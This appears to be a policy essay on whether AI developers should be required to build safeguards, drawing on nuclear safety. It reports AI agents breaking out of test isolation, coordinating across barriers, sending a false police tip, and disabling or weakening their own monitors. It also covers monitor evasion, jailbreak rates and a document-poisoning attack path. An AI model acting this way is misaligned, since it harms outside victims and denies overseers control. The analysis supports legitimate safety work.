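In July 2026, Illinois enacted SB 315, which makes large developers hire an independent auditor every year. No other state had required this (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The audits start in 2028. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). Governor JB Pritzker told Capitol News Illinois and other reporters that Congress and the president should have passed a similar law but were unwilling.

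The auditor checks whether the company complies with the law, not whether its safeguards would stop a catastrophe. A company could follow a weak plan perfectly. In their statements, Hochul and Pritzker explain why a state should act when Washington doesn't, but they offer no evidence about the hazard.

### The White House accord and the bills in Congress

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord. The companies promised to put technical controls on their models, have an internal team check that the controls work, use an outside auditor, and have a board committee oversee all of this. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the stated reason, that every company is responsible for developing its technology safely and in a way that builds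 trust.

The first layer comes closest to an engineered barrier, because its controls are supposed to keep models from breaking into computer systems. But *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord has no legal force, and according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it names no common auditor or testing method. All four layers also depend on one company's management, which could weaken them all at once if it decided to rush a release, so they are less independent than four separate safeguards would be. In early December, a White House task force set a deadline of 31 December for hiring the auditors.

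Congress has passed no comprehensive law on AI. *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that executive orders and agency proposals have tried to override state laws, but none is a statute. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three serious proposals, all of which would let the government block dangerous models. Under the strictest, a draft called the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would work inside the companies, and models would have to meet federal safety standards before release. Officials could also limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of these measures would start only 18 months after the bill became law.

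Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill. Under it, the government could block a model only by persuading a federal judge that the model posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that no disclosed incident has done harm on that scale. Because Anthropic's draft puts the burden of proof on the government, a model would stay on sale if the evidence about it were inconclusive. The SAFE AI Act puts the burden on the developer, who would first have to show that it met the standards.

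### SB 1047 and the shutdown requirement

California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024, was the clearest attempt to require an engineered safeguard before any AI catastrophe. It applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train. The bill required developers to implement "the capability to promptly enact a full shutdown" before training began (Digital Trends, *California governor vetoes expansive AI safety bill*). This duty covered only models that the developer directly controlled (Los Angeles Times, *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*, 2024). The bill also required a written safety plan and, later, outside audits.

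Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, argued mainly that AI companies themselves acknowledged the risks were real and growing, and that their voluntary commitments were unenforceable. The bill's findings also included the risk that, without proper human control, future models could help people create weapons of mass destruction.

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed that California could not "afford to wait for a major catastrophe" before acting, but objected that the bill was "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis" of what AI systems can do and where they are heading. He also criticised it for singling out models by size. He argued that this could give people a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, and that it would hold large models to strict standards even for basic tasks. In a statement published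 by the California State Senate, Wiener rejected the suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis and said that leading AI researchers had helped write it.

Newsom's complaint about size is hard to reconcile with his signing of SB 53 exactly a year later. That law keeps the same threshold of 10^26 operations but drops the shutdown requirement.

The complaint about evidence is stronger, but it applies to some parts of the bill more than others, and the veto message doesn't discuss shutdown separately. Suppose a tested shutdown system costs a developer $10 million a year to keep ready and always works. If it prevents accidents that do $500 million of harm, the smallest amount the bill was meant to prevent, it is worth the money only if they would otherwise happen more often than once in 50 years. For an accident that does $100 billion of harm, once in 10,000 years is enough. Nobody in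 2024 could rule out a rate that low, so a supporter could justify the requirement without a trajectory analysis, provided that such an accident is possible.

It is much less certain that a shutdown would always work. A developer can't switch off a stolen copy of a model, and the bill didn't require it to. Even for a model on the developer's own computers, someone has to detect the danger and be willing to cut off every customer. Evidence on these points would have been more relevant to the shutdown requirement than a forecast of AI capabilities.

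A similar requirement is now before Congress. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July 2026, the Department of Homeland Security would require companies to keep the ability to stop their largest systems. It could also order a shutdown after an incident, and defying an emergency order could cost a company $20 million a day. Lieu argues that AI systems could otherwise cause "catastrophic harm", according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The sponsors introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into another company's systems. But the bill might not have covered that break-in, which began during a test of an unreleased model. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it applies only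 to systems offered to outside customers and to incidents outside structured testing.

### How much evidence should come first?

After the veto, Newsom asked Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and other experts for a "science-based trajectory analysis", according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Li, Jennifer Chayes and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar published the resulting *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* with a working group in June 2025. The report set a lower bar for evidence than the veto message had implied, accepting simulations, experiments and lessons from other industries as well as observed harm. It gives the example of a nuclear weapon, which people can predict would do great damage without seeing one explode.

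The report recommended transparency, outside evaluation, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers, and SB 53 cites it as a basis for the law. The best argument for starting with transparency is that the developers hold most of the evidence. Tobacco companies knew more about smoking than they told the public, and an earlier duty to disclose would have improved later decisions. Disclosure rules also cost little and are easy for a legislature to revise. John Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier* (AEI, 2026) adds that AI changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up.

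A critic can reply that disclosure doesn't prevent an accident that happens before anyone acts on the information. The nuclear comparison also has limits. Physicists could use the theory of fission to predict that an explosion was possible, but researchers have no comparable theory for predicting what a larger AI model will do. Knowing that a bomb would be destructive also doesn't help anyone estimate how often one will go off.

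In *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (2025), Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher who also worked on the California report, and a large group of colleagues argued that policy should be based on evidence and designed to produce more of it, for example through legal protection for outside researchers who test models. An important idea in the paper is marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what people could already do with a search engine or older software. Without that comparison, a regulator might require an expensive safeguard against a danger that the model barely increases and neglect a larger one.

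Marginal risk is hard to apply to an accident with no precedent, because there is nothing to compare it with. Small margins can also accumulate. If each of ten successive models raises a danger by 10% over the one before, no single release looks alarming, but the danger ends up 2.6 times as high. A regulator can catch this increase by measuring every model against the same baseline.

Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argued in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that a high standard of proof leads regulators to neglect dangers that are new or hard to measure, and that the companies best placed to study those dangers have reasons not to publish the results. A lack of evidence for a danger means little if nobody is required to look for it. Tobacco companies in the 1960s and fossil fuel companies in the 1980s called for more evidence to delay regulation.

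Defenders of a high standard can answer that these examples come from industries whose products turned out to be harmful. Experiments with recombinant DNA, by contrast, gave reassuring results, and NIH was right to relax most of its precautions. An industry's motives for asking for evidence also don't show that a particular safeguard works.

The two groups disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Casper and his colleagues want the first rules to help people find and study risks, and most of their fifteen proposals would fit easily into the California report. The groups disagree mainly about what to require while the evidence is coming in. In 2024 Bommasani and others proposed that policymakers agree in advance which findings should trigger which responses. This would shorten the delay, but it works only if the finding comes early enough to respond before the accident.

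The case for waiting to require a safeguard is weaker when a mistake would be harder to correct later. A legislature that starts with a weak reporting rule can strengthen it a year later and lose only a year of reports. But a company can't protect a model from theft after somebody has stolen it, or recall one after publishing it for anyone to download. Lyman made the same point about the containment at Kemmerer.

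### Liability and resilience

Some scholars would prefer that regulators not choose safeguards. Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, proposed in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that developers should pay for the harm their systems do even if they took reasonable care. Developers, who know their systems best, would then have to decide which safeguards are worth the cost, and the government wouldn't need to estimate the probability of an accident in advance.

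The main difficulty is that a company can't pay more than it owns. Suppose a safeguard costs $50 million a year and reduces the yearly chance of a $1 trillion accident by 1 in 1,000. It is worth $1 billion a year to society. But it saves a company with $20 billion of assets at most $20 million a year, so the company does better without it. The nuclear industry faced this limit in 1957, when private insurers offered only $60 million of cover per reactor, less than 1% of the damage in WASH-740's worst case. Congress added $500 million of government cover and capped the industry's liability at the total.

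Weil proposes adding punitive damages to awards for smaller accidents that could easily have been catastrophes. In the example, the company would leave $980 billion of harm unpaid. Courts could make up the difference by adding $980 million to each award if there were 1,000 such accidents for every catastrophe, but if there were only ten, they would have to add $98 billion, which the company doesn't have. So liability works best for dangers that cause many smaller accidents before a catastrophe. Weil also favours compulsory insurance, which would give insurers a reason to demand safeguards before an accident.

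State senator Jerry McNerney introduced SB 813 in California in 2025. Under the original text, the attorney general would approve private expert bodies to certify AI systems, and certified developers would have a defence in injury lawsuits. Supporters argued that specialists could keep safety standards up to date better than legislators could. But certifiers that depend on developers for business may compete by being lenient, and the legal defence would weaken developers' incentive to look for dangers that the certifier had missed.

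Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, prefer resilience, or strengthening society's defences so that an AI failure or attack does less harm. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argued that whether a model is dangerous depends on how people use it, which its developer often can't see. A model can't detect whether an email it writes is part of a fraud, but the recipient's email filter might. They also warned that tight restrictions on who may build powerful AI would concentrate it in a few companies, whose failures could then affect everyone.

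The strongest argument for resilience is that it needs less evidence about AI. A hospital that can detect a new disease quickly is useful in a natural epidemic, so the money isn't wasted if AI never helps anyone start one. But better defences take years to build, and they help only if people have time to respond and can recover afterwards. In nuclear safety, resilience corresponds to the fifth level of defence in depth, which limits the harm from a release that has already happened. American regulators require owners of large reactors to have a containment structure as well as an evacuation plan.

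## What evidence exists for mandatory AI safeguards

Legislators have mostly justified AI safety rules by describing what advanced models might do. More direct evidence now comes from tests, a series of accidents in 2026 and early attempts at risk modelling. This evidence supports some safeguards much better than others.

### Worst cases without an upper limit

The radioactive material inside a reactor limits the harm it can do, so in 1957 the AEC could publish upper estimates of the damage from an accident without knowing its probability. There is no agreed limit of this kind for AI. California's threshold for a catastrophe is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) uses "catastrophe" for harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic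 joined hundreds of researchers in signing a statement that ranked the risk of human extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) describes the potential harms of advanced AI systems as "unbounded" because these systems can change the setting they work in. A rocket can also fail catastrophically, but only within well-understood limits. The harm an AI model can do also depends on things outside it, such as which computers it can reach, what people ask it to do and how well its targets are defended, so nobody can find the worst case by inspecting the model the way an engineer can add up the fission products in a reactor core.

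The greater the harm an accident would cause, the rarer it can be and still justify the cost of a safeguard. If the harm had no limit, any probability above zero would justify almost any safeguard.

The AEC avoided this problem by choosing a particular accident, a broken pipe, and working out what would follow. An AI regulator could do the same with a stolen model or with a system under test that gets into outside computers. Engineers can examine how each would happen and estimate the harm from what the system could reach.

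### What the tests measure

Developers and government institutes test models for dangerous abilities, often before release. In April 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network in three of ten attempts. No earlier model had finished it. But the simulated network had no active defenders, so the institute couldn't say whether the model would succeed against a well-protected company.

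Dangerous abilities aren't confined to the largest developers' models. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) describes how University of Toronto researchers showed that publicly available models could power a worm, a program that spreads between computers. Safeguards on a big developer's servers wouldn't stop such a worm.

A successful attack in a test proves that the ability exists, but a failed attack is weaker evidence that it doesn't, because the testers may not have found the right way to elicit it. Models may also behave differently when there are signs of a test. The engineers at LOFT had plenty of trouble with their instruments, but the behaviour of the water they studied did not depend on whether it was being tested.

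Even a reliable test of ability is only one input to an estimate of risk. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point out that a test score doesn't measure how likely anyone is to use an ability, or how much harm would follow. They see more promise in realistic simulations like the institute's and in uplift studies, which measure how much better novices do at a task with a model's help.

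*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a paper from Anthropic, describes programs that screen users' requests and a model's answers for dangerous material. The company generated 10,000 attempts to extract forbidden information, of which 86% succeeded against the unprotected model and 4.4% against the protected one. Outside testers spent an estimated 3,000 hours attacking an earlier version without finding a method that worked on every forbidden question, although that version also refused too many harmless ones. Anthropic then invited the public to attack a more practical version, and within about a week four people had passed all eight levels of the challenge.

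The safeguard clearly works better than nothing. But the 4.4% figure comes from a particular set of attempts, and real attackers will reuse whichever ones succeed.

### The break-ins of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of its AI agents, programs that use a model to carry out long tasks with little supervision. The agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Інше ТВ's *Бунт алгоритмів* (2026), a Ukrainian news article, reports that more than 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged over 70,000 messages and files within a week, and that about 700 took part in the attack. The barriers separating the agents from each other and the test from the outside world had therefore both failed.

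Anthropic disclosed later that month that its models had breached three organisations during tests. In this case, a barrier was missing from the start. According to TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a security company executive, a misunderstanding with an outside testing partner had left the test machines connected to the internet, although the models had been told they were in an offline simulation. A harmful software package from one test ended up on 15 outside systems.

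Monitoring also failed. In July, an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police during testing, and TechRadar reports that nobody at the company noticed for 72 days.

These events are much better evidence than a forecast. They show that agents can get into real companies' systems without anyone telling them to, and that two leading developers failed to isolate their tests. They don't show how often this happens in ordinary use. OpenAI's agents were taking a hacking test, which is a poor guide to what an agent does when someone asks it to book a flight.

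The public record is also thin. OpenAI agreed to outside investigations of the Hugging Face break-in, but GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* describes such investigations as limited and voluntary, and says they left important questions open. California officials said the break-in didn't meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI notified the EU authorities, but EU rules don't require an independent investigation. At the end of November, *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) said that companies still decide how, when and what to report.

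### Are these precursors?

In October 2026 three US agencies published voluntary practices for handling AI control incidents and near misses. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the agencies define a control incident as an event in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the operator's controls. They define a near miss as an event that stopped short of this but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of it.

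Under these definitions, the Hugging Face break-in was an incident, not a near miss, but it could still be a precursor to something worse. The NRC's scores measure how close an event came to core damage. The American definition of an AI near miss covers only how close an event came to a loss of control, not how far that loss of control would have been from a catastrophe.

Nobody can yet calculate how likely an AI incident is to become a catastrophe. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports that Manifold Security, which sells AI security products, counted 59 public incidents between July 2025 and September 2026. At that rate, if each incident had a 1-in-1,000 chance of becoming a catastrophe, the world should expect one about every 21 years, or every 21,000 years if the chance was one in a million. Choosing between these figures would require knowing what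 protection remained after each incident, but companies fully disclosed the root cause in only 24% of cases.

The number of cases is uncertain. A TechRadar article reports that four developers disclosed about 30 cases between July and October, and puts the true number at over 80. Nobody has published the number of tests that went as planned, so analysts can't calculate a rate from these counts.

The break-ins are precursors in the everyday sense, but nobody can score them as the NRC scores a failed generator. They can still support a rule, because the list of events is useful without a reliable accident rate, as it was in the NRC's 1982 study. Isolation failed at two developers, and outsiders were harmed both times, which is a good reason to require developers to check isolation before a test begins.

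### Risk models for AI

Wisakanto and colleagues adapted probabilistic risk assessment to AI by tracing a path from something a system can do to the harm that might follow. One of their examples is an AI system that answers questions by looking things up in a store of documents:

1. The system can add outside documents to its store.
2. Somebody could therefore plant a corrupted document.
3. The system takes in the document with the others.
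4. It retrieves the document later, while answering a routine question.
5. The false content leads it to send private data to the wrong person.
6. The people whose data it sent lose their privacy.

This resembles one branch of a nuclear event tree, but assessors get the numbers differently. Engineers can calculate how often a power grid fails from the failure rates of its transformers and lines. A neural network has no comparable parts with known failure rates, and its developer may change it every few months. The framework therefore asks assessors to choose broad bands for likelihood and severity and write down their reasons.

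Touzet and colleagues summarise the likelihood calculation as

P(harm) = P(ability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused)

Suppose the system can take in outside documents, somebody plants a corrupted one in 1 year out of 10, and this leads to a leak 1 time in 5. The chance of a leak is then 1 in 50 a year. If the 1-in-10 and 1-in-5 estimates could each be three times too high or too low, the chance could be anywhere from about 1 in 450 to about 1 in 6. That range reflects the uncertainty better than "1 in 50" does, but it may be too wide to settle whether a safeguard is worth its cost.

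Even without numbers, the path shows where a barrier would help. If the system cannot send data outside the company, the accident stops at the fifth step, even if no one notices the corrupted document.

Touzet and colleagues also compared how five sectors prove safety: nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines. All five combine estimates of probability with fixed tests that a system must pass. An airliner, for example, must be able to climb away safely if an engine fails at the worst moment of take-off, however rarely that happens. The US Navy's submarine safety programme goes furthest, certifying a hull only on verifiable evidence, such as measurements and material records, and not on probabilistic assessments. Engineers still use probabilities for novel hazards such as lithium-ion batteries.

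They concluded from the comparison that AI needs fixed guarantees too, but that developers can't provide them for models whose inner workings they don't understand. They call for research into AI systems with provable safety properties. That research may take a long time, but regulators don't always have to wait for it. Just as the Navy's inspectors verify a hull without predicting the sea, an inspector can verify that a test computer has no outside connection without understanding the model that runs on it.

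In 2026 Jackson and colleagues published a list of unsolved problems, based on a workshop with 22 experts. The most basic is that nobody can check models of AI catastrophes against real ones, since none has happened, and companies document near misses poorly. Most models cover only a few scenarios, so their totals may be lower bounds. Regulators can use a lower bound to help show that a safeguard is needed, but not to show that a system is safe.

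Most models also rely on the assumption that their inputs are independent, and the workshop found that analysts rarely justify this. The number of pairs of inputs that might be linked rises from ten in a model with five inputs to 45 in a model with ten. Some analysts have begun to use language models in place of human experts, which adds another link because the source of the estimate resembles the system being assessed.

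The experts suggested using several models and checking whether their results agree. Two models might give different estimates of the yearly damage but both rank one safeguard above another for how much of it they prevent. As with reactors, the ranking may be more reliable than the total. But agreement is weaker evidence if the models share an assumption, and most of them assume independence.

### Critics of the nuclear analogy

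Some critics think regulators shouldn't compare AI with nuclear technology at all. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that apply lessons from nuclear technology to AI, and collects the main objections. Critics argue that AI is useful for almost everything, while a nuclear weapon has one purpose. They also argue that software is hard to detect, private companies do much of the research, experts disagree about the dangers, and nobody knows how fast the technology will develop.

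Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even when the two things differ, because it helps to learn that a nuclear policy would fail for AI. This is right, but it is a stronger reason to study nuclear history than to adopt any particular rule from it.

Many of the objections concern weapons and treaties. Software is hard to detect, which matters a great deal to an international inspector looking for a secret project but much less to a national regulator dealing with a company that has announced its product. The objection that AI has many uses is more serious for safety barriers, because it makes accidents harder to list in advance. But it affects some safeguards more than others, so it is better to test each premise of the case for containment separately than to accept or reject the whole analogy.

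### Can anyone specify the hazard?

A containment building is easier to justify than an AI safeguard because engineers know what it has to hold. Jackson and colleagues argue that specialists can specify and bound the ways a nuclear plant fails, but can't do this for general-purpose AI in an open-ended setting. Wisakanto and colleagues add that a system can cause harm when it works well, not only when it breaks down, so a list of malfunctions would leave out some of the worst cases.

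Developers don't seem to be closing this gap. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared twelve developers' published safety plans with practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Most scored close to zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks.

The contrast with nuclear power is only partial, because containment was worth having even while the AEC overlooked the risk of a molten core. Similarly, a developer can keep a test system off the internet without predicting what the system would do there. The premise holds for a few well-defined dangers, such as theft of a model or an escape from a test, but not for the harm that AI as a whole might do.

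### Does the barrier work?

Complete isolation works because a computer with no network connection physically can't attack anything over a network. But developers may not set it up correctly, and the evidence from 2026 indicates that they sometimes don't.

Other safeguards have less evidence to support them. Filters on dangerous requests have passed some tests and failed others. Stelling and colleagues found that developers' plans for preventing loss of control mostly describe research that the companies hope to do. The twelve plans scored between 8% and 34% overall, with a median of 18%. The scores measure written promises, so a company may do more or less in practice than its plan suggests. Still, a regulator who mandated safeguards against loss of control today would often be requiring something that nobody has built.

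### Is the barrier independent of the system?

A barrier is most valuable when its failures are independent of the failures it guards against. Suppose an AI agent attempts something dangerous once in 10,000 tasks, and a monitoring program misses 1 in 100 dangerous actions. If these failures are independent, a dangerous action gets past the monitor once in a million tasks.

Many monitors are themselves language models, trained in much the same way as the agents they watch. A monitor may therefore miss a dangerous action for the same reason the agent took it, which is a common-cause failure. If the monitor misses half of this agent's dangerous actions, one gets through in every 20,000 tasks, fifty times the rate in the first calculation. Testing the monitor on a general collection of dangerous actions won't reveal this, because the collection doesn't match the agent's own mistakes.

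An AI system may also undermine the barrier itself. Stelling and colleagues warn that advanced models might hide dangerous abilities during tests or get around developers' limits. Apollo Research, a British testing organisation, reported in 2024 that some models, when told to pursue a goal above all else, occasionally switched off a monitoring program that stood in their way. The researchers had designed the situations to make this possible, so the result doesn't show how often it would happen in normal work. A TechRadar article also states that agents have weakened their own monitors in practice.

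A reactor's molten core can also break the containment meant to hold it, but molten fuel flows downwards, and engineers can calculate how much concrete it will melt. An AI agent can try one way out after another, and a developer may run many agents at once. If each agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a flaw in a barrier, and 1,200 agents search independently, there is about a 70% chance that at least one will find it. If that agent can send messages to the others, as the agents in the Hugging Face attack could, it can share the flaw and they can all get past the barrier.

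Nuclear regulators have experience with hazards that look for weaknesses, but it comes from security rather than accident prevention. American plants must be able to defeat a "design-basis threat", a type of armed attack that the NRC specifies. Mock attackers test the guards at least once every three years. The NRC can require this without estimating how often terrorists will attack, because the exercise assumes an attack is already under way.

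*AI Control* (Greenblatt, Shlegeris and colleagues, 2023) applies a similar idea to AI. The researchers assumed that a capable model, GPT-4, was trying to slip deliberately flawed code past its developer. One team made the attack as effective as it could, while the other defended with a weaker model, GPT-3.5, and a limited amount of human checking. The drawback of this form of diversity is that a weaker model, though less likely to plot against its users, misses more. The exercise measures how well the barrier performs when the system is working against it, which a regulator needs to know, but it doesn't make the barrier independent of the system.

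### Can anyone estimate how often it fails?

In a sample safety target from Buhl and colleagues, an AI system must have less than a 1-in-10-million chance per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. By the rule of three, showing this from experience alone would take about 30 million years of operation without such an event. Developers replace their models long before collecting even a small part of that record.

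Smaller failures are easier to count. If inspectors check a representative sample of 300 test environments and find no unintended internet connections, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 100 environments have one. This doesn't directly measure the risk of catastrophe, but it does measure the barrier that failed in 2026, and a regulator could collect the figures within a year.

### Is the cost tolerable?

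The first published version of Anthropic's filters increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. A company that spends $10 billion a year on running its models would pay almost $2.4 billion more. The filters also made the model refuse an additional 0.38% of ordinary requests, or 380,000 in every 100 million. Anthropic reported that a later version added about 1% to the computation. A regulator who mandated a specific design in 2025 might therefore have forced companies to keep an expensive version, while a performance standard would have let them switch.

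Isolating a test costs little compared with training the model. Isolating an agent sold as a product would remove most of its value, because it can't book a flight or answer an email without internet access. A regulator would therefore need much better evidence about the danger before requiring isolation for products.

### Barriers that don't rely on the model

Supporters of mandatory safeguards can address the problem of independence by choosing barriers that work regardless of how the model behaves. The American agencies take this approach. National Law Review reports that they recommend giving AI agents only the access they need, using each test machine only once, and allowing outbound traffic only to approved addresses through a monitored gateway. They also tell developers to expect agents to often find and exploit setup mistakes.

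Such barriers vary in how independent they are. An unplugged cable is a passive barrier, and the agent cannot reconnect it however skilled it is. A gateway is an active barrier that runs on software, which may contain flaws, so its strength depends partly on how good the agent is at finding them. Rules that limit what an agent may do on a company's own systems depend even more on this skill.

Isolation has already been tried and has failed, which is an objection to requiring it but also a reason to test it. The AEC's analysts considered a similar failure in 1965, when they based their worst case on a containment with an open door. Reactor owners test their buildings for leaks, and a developer can likewise try to reach the internet from a test machine before putting an agent on it. If a regulator required this check and had someone outside the company confirm it, the rule would address the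 failure behind the Anthropic breaches at little cost.

But isolation can't protect the public from a model once people are using it. Developers then have to base their case for safety on the model itself or on the safeguards around it.

### Who has to prove safety?

A safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer. Buhl and colleagues define it as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given setting. The developer states where the argument applies, what level of safety the system must reach, why they believe it reaches that level, and the evidence for each step. The reviewer assumes that the system is unsafe until the argument shows otherwise.

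The simplest safety argument for present models is that they aren't capable enough to do serious harm. This argument becomes harder to make as models do better on capability tests. A developer must then argue that its safeguards would stop the harm, or that the model wouldn't attempt it.

In September 2026, OpenAI called for safety cases before frontier training. A review just before release would have come too late to prevent that summer's break-ins, which happened during tests. But a model can't be tested before it exists, so the safety case would have to rest on results from earlier models and on the barriers around the training itself, which are the part an inspector can check.

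Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners consider them effective. Nancy Leveson, a software safety researcher, has argued that people who set out to prove a system safe tend to overlook evidence that it isn't. A British Nimrod military aircraft had a safety case when it caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people aboard. An official review found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe, and had missed the danger that destroyed it.

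Leveson proposes that people who write safety cases try to show that the system is unsafe. The workshop's experts wanted reviewers who don't also sell services to the developer. Both would help, but neither would supply missing evidence. Stelling and colleagues found that all twelve developers scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Until someone sets that limit, a reviewer can't judge whether a system is safe enough.

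Buhl and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to assure the safety of much more dangerous systems. If that is still true when a developer wants to build one, an honest reviewer would have to reject the developer's safety case, and a law requiring safety cases would act as a ban until researchers learned how to provide that assurance. A government that isn't prepared to enforce that ban will come under pressure to accept a weaker argument.
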